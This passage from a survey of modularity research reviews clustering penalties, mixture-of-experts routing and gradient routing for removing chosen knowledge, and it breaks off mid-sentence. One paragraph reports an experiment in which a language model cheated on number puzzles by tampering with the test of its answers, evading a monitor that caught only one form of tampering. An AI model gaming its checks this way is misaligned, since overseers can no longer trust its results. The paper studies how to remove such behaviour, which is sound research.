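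Another experiment tested whether a task with separate parts leads to clustered wiring. Each image showed two narrow digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could benefit from processing the halves separately. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered relative to shuffled versions of themselves, although their n-cuts were no lower. The experiment measured only the wiring, so the clusters may not correspond to the two halves of the image.

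### A claim of specialization that did not survive comparison

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler score, which they call clusterability:

C = sum of w² within clusters ÷ sum of all w²

They then trained networks to minimize:

task loss − λC

The researchers fix the clusters in advance as blocks of equal size, without regard to what the neurons do. With k clusters, randomly arranged weights have a C of about 1/k. The paper gives λ as 40 in its main text and 20 in its list of settings, and reports stable results for various values of λ.

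Two rounds of fine-tuning were enough to raise the clusterability of Pythia-70M with four clusters from 0.24 to 0.966. Because the score uses squared weights, weak connections barely affect it, even when they add up to a substantial share of the total weight. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. If these all had one size and the connections within clusters all had another, a score of 0.966 would mean that a connection between clusters was about 11 percent as strong as one within a cluster. Together, the connections between clusters would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

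Golechha and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether single clusters were sufficient or necessary. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they concluded that the clusters specialize in certain classes.

That test covered only the network trained for modularity. With four clusters and ten classes, some cluster is likely to matter more than the others for recognizing deer even if the division is arbitrary. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a new version of the paper released in July 2025, compared the modular networks with ordinary ones and found no extra specialization.

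The results for language models can also be read differently. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with four clusters in its MLPs, selected predictions that the intact model got right, and kept one cluster at a time. About 30 percent of these predictions failed whichever cluster remained in an ordinary model with the same division, compared with about 1 percent in the modular model. The main text of the February version takes this to mean that most predictions need just one or two clusters.

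According to the paper's appendix, however, the figure counts how many clusters are insufficient on their own. A count of one, which was more common in the modular model, means that each of the other three was sufficient alone. The clusters would then be largely interchangeable rather than specialized. They may also have contributed little to these predictions, since the attention heads, which the researchers did not divide into clusters, could have computed much of the result.

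In another experiment, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while every part of it became completely clustered. Its embeddings had frequency patterns very similar to those found earlier in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues infer that the clustered model uses the same algorithm, so the penalty can rearrange a network's connections without changing how it calculates.

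The finding that remains in the July version is that modular networks have smaller circuits. The researchers pruned each network separately for each class and counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61 percent more weights on average than those in the modular one. On MNIST, they had about 38 percent more.

The penalty may cause this reduction simply by leaving the network with fewer useful weights. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights. A circuit contains at most about 1 percent of them, or about 2,700. The clustered layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which 3,072 run between clusters. The penalty pushes these 3,072 towards zero, so pruning can discard most of them even if the network divides its work as before. Comparing the modular network with one that had lost as many weights at random would help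 show whether the reduction comes from having fewer useful weights or from a change in how the network divides its work.

### What clusters do when nobody trained for them

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) developed tests that could provide the missing comparisons. They divided the neurons of ordinary image classifiers into clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activations, and compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

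They measured a cluster's importance by removing it and recording the drop in accuracy. In VGG-16, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, removing a typical cluster did about 13 to 50 percent more damage than removing a random group, depending on how they had formed the clusters. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, removing a typical cluster did less damage than removing a random group. Even there, an unusually large share of clusters ranked among the most damaging to remove, so clustering can find some important groups even when most of the groups it finds are not important.

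The next test was whether removing a cluster harmed some classes much more than others. In most cases, removing a cluster was no more selective than removing random neurons, and often less. The neurons in a cluster did tend to respond to similar visual features. Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite each cluster and each random group as strongly as possible, and the clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than the random groups did to theirs.

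This result is partly circular when the clusters come from correlated activations, because neurons that are active together should be easy to excite together. Clusters based only on weights avoid this problem, and in two VGG networks trained on ImageNet they responded about 9 to 22 percent more strongly than random groups. That suggests a modest link between wiring and function, but it doesn't show what any cluster does. The researchers recommend their tests for finding groups worth investigating, but caution that the scores may not reflect specialization that people can understand.

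Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) used similar methods in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* and concluded that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. Based on the 2021 evidence, this specialization need not match the classes a network recognizes or any other obvious division.

A few connections between modules can be enough to prevent specialization. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) ran an earlier version of the two-module digit experiment, with larger modules, and found an even stricter limit. By two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only when less than 1% of the possible connections between the modules remained. This may be why the agents with a module for each direction gave clearer results than the clustered image classifiers. At strong penalties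 in the obstacle tasks, the agents' modules became fully independent.

Specialization can also vary with depth, so a single score for a whole network may hide differences between layers. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that stronger L1 penalties concentrated the weights for particular tasks in later layers, while the earliest layer remained comparatively unspecialized. Soligo and colleagues similarly saw independent modules emerge in later layers before earlier ones, with sharing persisting in the first layer. Early layers may compute features that several tasks need. If so, splitting those layers into separate modules would make the network compute the same features more than once.

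Modules can also be trained directly to do different jobs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux, 2026) uses one objective that concentrates each image on a few modules and another that encourages different images to use different modules. Some modules came to respond to broad categories, such as dogs or vehicles, without any module labels. When only a few modules were active at a time during training, each could also work by itself. The same competition still produced specialists when all the modules were active, but they depended on one another, so studying one in isolation would give an incomplete account of what it does.

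## Does routing inputs to experts give each expert a recognizable job?

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model split each block of ordinary neurons into separate experts before training, so the model doesn't need a penalty to create modules. Within a layer, no weight connects one expert to another. Training then determines what each expert does. The neurons inside experts seem easier to interpret than those in dense models, but a whole expert usually serves several unrelated purposes, and its subject matter depends heavily on how training balances the experts' use.

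### One token and four experts

For a token with activations h, the router computes a score zᵢ for each expert by multiplying h by a list of trained weights and adding up the products. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest shares, multiplies each expert's output by its share, and adds the results to get y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h).

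Here is an invented example with four experts and k = 2:

| Expert | Score | Share | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.47) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | not computed | none |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | not computed | none |

The layer's output is (0.64, 0.47). Some models first rescale the chosen shares to add up to 1, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27. Some also include shared experts that process every token.

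### How balancing can work against specialization

Left alone, routers tend to overuse a few experts. As Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, explain, an expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training improves faster and so attracts still more tokens, while the others hardly learn. Designers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss:

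N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert.

Whether this loss allows specialization depends on how much text it covers at a time. Suppose that each of four experts handles one subject, that the training text contains equal amounts of the four subjects, and that the router always gives the right expert a share of 1. Over the whole text, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4, so the loss is 1, the value for even use. But in a batch that contains only computer code, one expert has f = P = 1, and the loss is 4, the highest possible. If training computes the loss on small batches that each cover one subject, the router can lower it only by spreading each subject across more experts.

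Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that common training software did compute the loss on small batches. They trained the same model, with 3.4 billion parameters, while balancing over different numbers of passages at a time:

| Passages balanced together | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.383 |
| 2 for the first tenth of training, then 512 | 7.283 |
| 512 | 7.199 |

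With large batches, some experts handled far more code, mathematics or literature than others did, but with small batches these differences were slight. Switching to large batches after a tenth of training recovered only about half of the benefit, so early routing patterns seem hard to undo.

Two controls support the explanation. In shorter runs, perplexity was 8.167 when balancing over 4 passages and 8.038 when balancing over 512. Balancing over a random sample of tokens from the 512 passages, no larger than the 4-passage batch, gave 8.041, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text, not the amount. Weakening the 4-passage penalty to an eighth of its strength lowered perplexity only to 8.159. But Qiu and colleagues measured specialization only by how often the router chose each expert for each subject, which is weak evidence of what the experts compute.

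A newer method, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. The bias rises if the expert is underused and falls if it is overused. It doesn't change the shares that weight the outputs, and it adds nothing to the training loss. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says the method gives experts "maximum freedom to specialize". That seems too strong, because small batches hurt this method too. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the method balanced over 512 passages instead of 4.

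Experts can specialize while sharing tokens evenly across a large and varied body of text. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) added losses that encourage experts to differ and found no effect on balance. In one of its models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the busiest expert received about 3.5 times its fair share of tokens with a balancing loss and about 7 times without one. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) also reports that its specialization losses left the balancing loss almost unchanged.

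In *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026), nudging the router towards different experts for different categories of data, such as languages, improved the model under normal balancing, but a strong balancing loss suppressed the benefit. Some designs may not need a balancing loss. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which restricts the routes tokens can take through the experts in successive layers, got its best accuracy on two tests without one.

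### Superposition in small mixtures

Routing could also make features easier to separate inside each expert. Features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other, because the experts have separate weights. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by turning the toy model of Elhage and colleagues into a mixture. Each network had to compress 100 features into a total of 20 dimensions:

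| Network | Dimensions in each expert | Experts used per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 (no experts) | not applicable |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

The number of features per dimension, their measure of superposition, fell with each step down the table. The arrangements also changed gradually, rather than switching abruptly as Elhage and colleagues saw in dense networks.

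In this experiment, the dense network reconstructed its inputs better than every mixture at every feature frequency, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The paper's abstract, however, suggests that mixtures may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from having more experts, because the number of experts used per input rose too, and the formula for features per dimension divides by that number. If the usage weights in the formula already add up to 1, as the paper's description implies, this division alone would halve the score for the mixture that uses two experts per input and cut it to a fifth for the one that uses five.

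Less superposition doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, either. Chaudhari and colleagues call features monosemantic when their directions don't overlap, even if those directions don't line up with neurons. By that definition, the features in the copying network rotated by 45 degrees would be monosemantic, although both of its neurons respond to both inputs.

Specialization in these networks depended partly on how the router was initialized. In 100 networks with ten experts each, 46 percent of experts represented no feature cleanly, and 39 percent represented exactly one. When an input contained only that one feature, the router sent it to the matching expert 67 percent of the time. Initializing the router with a separate set of features for each expert reduced the share of experts that represented no feature cleanly to 34 percent, and the router then always sent the input to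 the matching expert.

### Clearer neurons in language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in full-sized language models. They compared 12 models, some mixtures and some dense, on 58 concepts covering parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept is probably not spread over many. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 1.

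Mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and the difference was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the result. Scores were higher in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter.

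The comparison favours mixtures in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best layer of each dense model but the best single expert of each mixture. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so they searched 1,024 experts for each concept, and the best of so many is likely to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If an expert receives mostly LaTeX, the router has already separated LaTeX from other text, so the expert's neurons don't need to. This helps someone studying the model, but the router and the neuron produce the result together.

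A high score also doesn't rule out other meanings. The trend with sparser routing comes from comparing models that differ in training data, size and design as well as routing.

### Can one sentence describe a whole expert?

Herbst and colleagues argue that whole experts can serve as readable modules, which would leave far fewer parts to describe. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it made its largest contributions to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert from these passages. A second language model then used the description to try to tell passages in which the expert was active from passages chosen for other experts. Most experts in three models scored above 0.8 on this test.

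Descriptions of what individual experts do are often narrow. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues text about Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out specific tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

They support this by sorting the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measuring how far each expert's preferred words differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 groups. However, finer groups tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do, because merging two groups can't increase the measured difference.

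In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached a different conclusion by studying when the router chooses an expert. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's use, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, its features should all fall into one group, whereas random features would fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert handled both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

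These averages are only about a third of the way from random to a single group, but one group may be too strict a standard. An expert on medicine might have features for anatomy, drugs and hospitals, which could fall into three groups. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If several experts share a subject, this rule could split that subject's features among them and make each expert look more mixed.

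They suggest that putting unrelated subjects in one expert is efficient because subjects such as C and spices seldom occur together and so rarely interfere, like rare features that share a neuron. Balancing load over small batches could add to this mixing by preventing the router from keeping a subject in one expert. This may matter for OLMoE, which appears in both studies and whose developers balanced load over small batches.

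The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable:

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages behind each description | those with the expert's largest contributions | those containing 45 predictive features, with and without the expert in use |
| Passages in the test | 10 with the expert highly active, 10 from other experts | 15 with the expert in use, 85 without |
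| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 of the descriptions | mostly above 0.8 | 0.60 for OLMoE, 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b |

Lasy and colleagues also applied their own test to the rival method, which scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Its descriptions of 19 percent of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero. Listing the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert scored 0.34 on OLMoE and 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b.

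The findings about neurons are compatible, because an expert can have one neuron for C and another for spices, each with a single meaning, while the expert as a whole serves both subjects. The findings about whole experts do conflict, and the evidence favours Lasy and colleagues. A description based on an expert's largest contributions may be right about those and still miss most of what the expert does, much as the strongest activations of SoLU neurons were a poor guide to their weak ones. But even the better descriptions are far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on the descriptions that the router would use an expert were right only about 47 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for guessing.

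An expert with features from several subjects might still have one job if it performs the same operation in each, such as closing brackets in both C and LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups inputs by meaning or by the processing they need.

### Smaller experts and more readable routers

If a model has too few experts to give each subject its own, one remedy is to add many more. Monet, a 2025 design by Park and others, has about 262,000 experts, and Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number grows. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, MoE-X, also from 2025, is instead designed to reduce polysemantic neurons within each expert, using wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that takes sparsity into account.

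Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert as small as possible. Their models have eight layers with 1,024 experts each, and only about 80 million parameters. A rank-1 expert computes:

E(h) = u × SiLU(d · h)

Here d and u are lists of trained weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Each expert is therefore a single neuron that reads along one direction, d, and writes along another, u. To see what an expert writes, the researchers found the ten words whose probability u raises most. For one expert, these include "before", "after" and "prior". For another, they include London, Paris and Berlin.

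The paper calls these experts "monosemantic by construction", but its own inspection suggests otherwise:

| Type of expert | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear specialist in one concept | 15% |
| Reads one concept and writes another | 8% |
| Handles very common tokens and stray symbols | 12% |
| Moderately polysemantic | 65% |

Writing along one direction doesn't give an expert one meaning, because the direction itself can favour unrelated words.

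These models also use cosine routing, which scores each expert by the angle between the token's vector and the expert's stored vector, called an anchor or centroid. An investigator can look up which tokens lie closest to an expert's anchor. An ordinary linear router also compares the token with a stored vector, but its scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle.

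Cosine routing doesn't seem to produce better specialists. In a second paper, *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), the same researchers trained matched models with 256 experts per layer, three with each kind of router. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing. Three language models, which weren't shown which router was used, rated how coherent each expert's tokens were for 2,041 experts. Cosine routing scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The raters classified 44 to 54 percent of experts as specializing in syntax, such as punctuation and word endings, and only 18 to 37 percent as specializing in topics.

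### Removing and amplifying experts

A recognizable list of words is only weak evidence of an expert's job, so Ternovtsii and Bilak changed individual rank-1 experts and measured the effect on the model's predictions. When the model was continuing the text "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in the seventh layer reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

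They also prevented the router from choosing the experts they had labelled as specialists in four categories:

| Category | Change in the probability of its words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Linking words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

Blocking the last two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this control is weak. A layer uses at most 12 of its 1,024 experts on a token, so a random expert was probably not in use. A more informative control for each specialist would be to block another expert that was in use on the same prompts.

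Amplification had larger effects. Moving the router's representation of each token towards the time expert's anchor raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321 percent. But this also changes how close the token is to every other anchor in the layer. The router may therefore select different experts, so the effect can't be attributed to one expert alone.

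Changing one expert's output avoids this problem. Replacing the places expert's output direction reduced the probability of place words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on the control prompts. This is good evidence that the expert helps predict place words, though the remaining probability must come from elsewhere in the network.

Herbst and colleagues tested OLMoE without removing anything. They calculated how much each expert directly contributed to a word that it should promote according to its description. The described expert was usually among the top eight contributors. However, OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so any chosen expert that contributes positively will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the described expert unused in 80 percent of cases. If the router used all experts equally, it would leave each one unused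 on 87.5 percent of tokens, so the 80 percent figure is not evidence of specialization. The useful finding is that the router consistently chose the expert on prompts that matched its description.

Lasy and colleagues cite experiments on larger models. In one, researchers removed half the experts and the model kept most of its ability to write code. In another, switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests. They point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but the expert may have many other roles.

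### What matters most?

Training can also group experts by subject without anyone labelling the text. In an ordinary mixture, the tokens of one document may go to nearly all the experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. The router fills the pool with the experts with the highest average share across the document. Different documents can have different pools, and the pool size varies at random during training. They had to balance expert use over many documents at once, because balancing over a few worked against the shared pools and made training unstable.

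The researchers trained this model and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens. Both have 128 experts per layer and use eight for each token. For each group of exam subjects, such as mathematics or history, the researchers then kept the most relevant experts and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, shared pools | Drop in accuracy, ordinary routing |
|---|---|---|
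| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

In the ordinary mixture, tokens with similar routing were prepositions, proper names or forms of "to be", whereas with shared pools they came from texts about health, politics or films.

This is strong evidence that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but it doesn't test whether the group is necessary. A group of 16 or 32 experts per layer is still a lot to interpret, and the result doesn't identify a recognizable job for any single expert. Wang and colleagues describe the full model as matching the ordinary one, although it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of the five sets of tests and 0.4 points higher on the other.

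In one experiment, the most useful way to divide inputs among experts did not quite match human categories. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. Routing by these five labels gave an error of 16.6, while learned routing did best with seven experts, with an error of about 15.7.

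Ternovtsii and Bilak's matched models allow a direct but small comparison of the design choices. By the end of training, all of these models routed each token to four experts. Another language model judged how similar in meaning each expert's most common tokens were.

| Change | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| From 128 to 256 experts | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| From a linear to a cosine router | 0.361 | 0.362 |
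| From one expert per token early in training to two | 0.362 | 0.326 |

Only the number of experts used per token early in training made a clear difference. These figures are limited evidence, because the first row comes from one run of each kind and a related automatic score showed almost no agreement with the language models' ratings.

A whole expert's subject matter seems to depend mostly on the routing rule, specifically on which tokens must share experts and how much text the load balancing covers. The formula that scores the experts matters much less. For individual neurons, the comparison of Mixtral with Qwen3 suggests that using a small fraction of many experts may matter more. To settle this, researchers would need to train otherwise identical large models and vary the number of experts and the number used per token separately.

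## Can training assign a computation to a chosen place?

With a modularity penalty or a learned router, parts of a network can specialise during training, and researchers then have to find out what each part does. Designers can instead choose where a computation will go before training begins. For instance, they can assign knowledge of virology to 80 particular neurons in each of several layers, then control which weights each training example can change. Deleting the chosen neurons can then remove most of the targeted ability, though the network often becomes somewhat worse at other tasks too.

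### Choosing which weights an example can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general method. The designer divides the weights into blocks and gives each training example x a mask, m_b(x), for every block b. In simplified form, training updates the weights in a block, θ_b, as follows:

θ_b ← θ_b − η × m_b(x) × ∂L(x)/∂θ_b

L(x) is the loss on the example and η is the learning rate. A mask of 1 allows the ordinary update, and a mask of 0 prevents it. Every block still contributes to the prediction, so the mask affects only what each block learns.

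Suppose a network has two blocks, B for biology and G for everything else. Each block has one weight for biology passages and one for general passages, all starting at zero. The network outputs the sum of the two blocks' weights for the passage's type, and the correct output is always 1.

| Training | B, biology | B, general | G, biology | G, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
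| Biology updates only B, general text only G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary training gives both blocks the same gradient, so each produces half the output on both types of passage, and deleting B halves that output. With masks, deleting B removes the biology output and leaves the general output at 1.

### Deleting the chosen block

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on several kinds of network:

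| Network | Examples with a mask | Chosen place |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that compresses images of digits to 32 numbers | digits 0–4 and digits 5–9 | one half of the 32 numbers for each group |
| Language model, 303 million parameters | the word "California" | one residual channel in layers 6 to 18 |
| Language model, 28 million parameters | words typical of stories about trees and forests | 64 extra neurons in each of five layers |
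| Language model, 700 million parameters | 20 words such as "virus" and "DNA" | 80 neurons in each of eight layers |
| Agent that moves around a 5-by-5 grid | games seen to end at a diamond or a ghost | one of two experts |

Most masks were 0 or 1, but the masks for the original neurons went as low as −0.75 on the tree stories. A negative mask reverses the update, so those neurons became worse at predicting the words.

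In the virology model, deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed both. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, and retrained it on two virology documents to test how much of its virology ability would return. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. The virology figure was still 0.17 with the 20 masked words left out, so the chosen neurons affected more than those words.

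Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, explain why deletion can harm unrelated abilities. If B's weight for general passages starts at 0.2 and never changes, G needs to learn only 0.8 to give the correct output of 1. Deleting B then leaves 0.8, even though B never learned from general text. They call this co-adaptation. In their experiments with masks, the damage from deletion grew as training went on.

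### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

One remedy is to switch B off during some of the general training, so that G learns to work alone. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this in a method called selective gradient masking:

| Text | Blocks that make the prediction | Blocks that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | B and G | B |
| Labelled as general | G | G |
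| Unlabelled | B and G | B and G |

Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which stops gradients from reaching earlier layers through those neurons and leaves the weights that read from them free to change. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero.

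The main test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The biology block had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For comparison, other models were trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

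The table gives each final loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99 percent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1 percent of its normal training computation.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more general text. Shilov and colleagues report masking's penalty for general knowledge as 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. Masking removed the most knowledge of biology while keeping more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter did.

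However, the model was already poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent, so much of the apparent removal was a failure to learn the subject. A looser version used a larger block and let biology text update some shared weights. Its penalty rose from 30 percent before deletion to 88 percent after. This is better evidence that the block held a useful ability, but more of that ability survived the deletion than in the stricter version.

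### Examples that nobody labelled

The main argument for using masks, rather than leaving labelled biology articles out of training, is that labels are never complete. A filter lets every unlabelled biology article through, and the whole network learns from it. With masks, the chosen block may take up much of what the network learns from these articles, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

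In the example with two blocks, suppose labelled passages have already raised B's biology weight to 0.9. An unlabelled biology passage may update both blocks, but the remaining error is only 0.1, so G's weight will rise by about 0.05. Without B, G's weight would have risen to 1. In a real network, B may also take a larger share of the update, because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and B's neurons already respond to biology.

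The story model gives some evidence for this. When some tree stories lacked labels, masking reduced the model's ability to predict tree stories more than filtering did, but it also did more harm to predictions of other stories. A rival design, DEMix, sent labelled tree stories through one expert and everything else through another. It failed unless every tree story had a label. This makes sense if absorption requires the chosen block to be active on unlabelled examples, because the block must be active to reduce the error that the other weights learn from.

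Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text affects the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish children's stories, with a removable block for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the block, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. It had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to training on less than 1 percent of them. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, and two languages are easier to tell apart than biology and medicine.

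Shilov and colleagues also checked which weights the two languages would change without masks. In the Spanish block, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients than English text did, but in the other weights the difference was small. Gradient sizes therefore only partly support absorption, and the researchers suggest that gradient directions may matter too.

The effect also appears in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 800 million parameters a removable block for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then hid half of the labels. With the relevant blocks deleted, the model predicted these subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered text did about as well as an ordinary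 model 85 percent of the way through.

The missing labels in these tests were random, but real labelling errors are more likely to follow a pattern, such as missing every article of one kind. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied patterned errors by training a model with eight billion parameters on number puzzles that it could solve honestly or by tampering with the test of its answer. A monitor recognized only one form of tampering, and those attempts updated only a removable block. Before the researchers deleted this block, the model used the recognized form in up to 38 percent of its attempts. After the deletion, all forms of tampering fell almost to zero. A model trained without masks still tampered in about 22 percent of its attempts after the same deletion.

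Absorption may not be the reason, because the model had already learned one easy way to cheat, and learning the others would have brought little benefit. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in their smaller experiments they did not see the strong separation of gradients between blocks that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They also warn that useful skills may end up in the removable block, and that cheating may persist if what the block learns doesn't extend to the forms that the monitor misses.

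### A place for each memorized document

Ghosal and colleagues wanted to remove a different kind of content, documents that a model has memorized because they appear many times in its training text. Masks that kept these documents away from the general neurons made the model worse, because the documents also teach ordinary language. Training therefore has to let every neuron learn the language while only some store the exact wording.

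Their solution, memorization sinks, controls which neurons are active instead of masking gradients. In the small experiments, 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP were always active, and the other 30 percent formed a pool. Each document's identification number switched on the same 30 percent of the pool whenever the document appeared. When shared neurons store a document's exact wording, later documents tend to overwrite it. The pool neurons assigned to that document are active less often, so they keep the wording for longer. They also reduce the error on the next repetition, which leaves the shared neurons with less to learn. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

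They tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. The method avoids most of the harm to general performance, but a substantial part of the memorization can remain in the shared neurons.

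A repeated document has a wrong label if it gets a different number than before, which makes it activate different neurons. In the small experiments, the method still worked when 10 percent of repetitions had wrong labels, but it worked much less well at 50 percent.

### Could a copy remain elsewhere?

A network that performs poorly after deletion may still have the ability. The rest of the network may contain a copy that the network no longer uses, or the deletion may have broken only the last step of the computation.

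For the digits, Cloud and colleagues looked for a copy directly by training a new decoder to redraw all ten digits from only the half of the code meant for 5–9. Its average error was 0.08 on those digits and 0.32 on 0–4, for which it drew nearly the same blur every time. The masks achieved this only in combination with an L1 penalty on the code. When the researchers trained an encoder only on 5–9 without the penalty, a new decoder could still redraw 0–4 from its codes with an error of 0.08, so a network may carry the information needed to handle a type of example it has never seen.

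Language models have no equally simple decoder for knowledge, so researchers retrain them and see how fast the ability returns. A hidden copy should make this quick. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model's original loss on biology:

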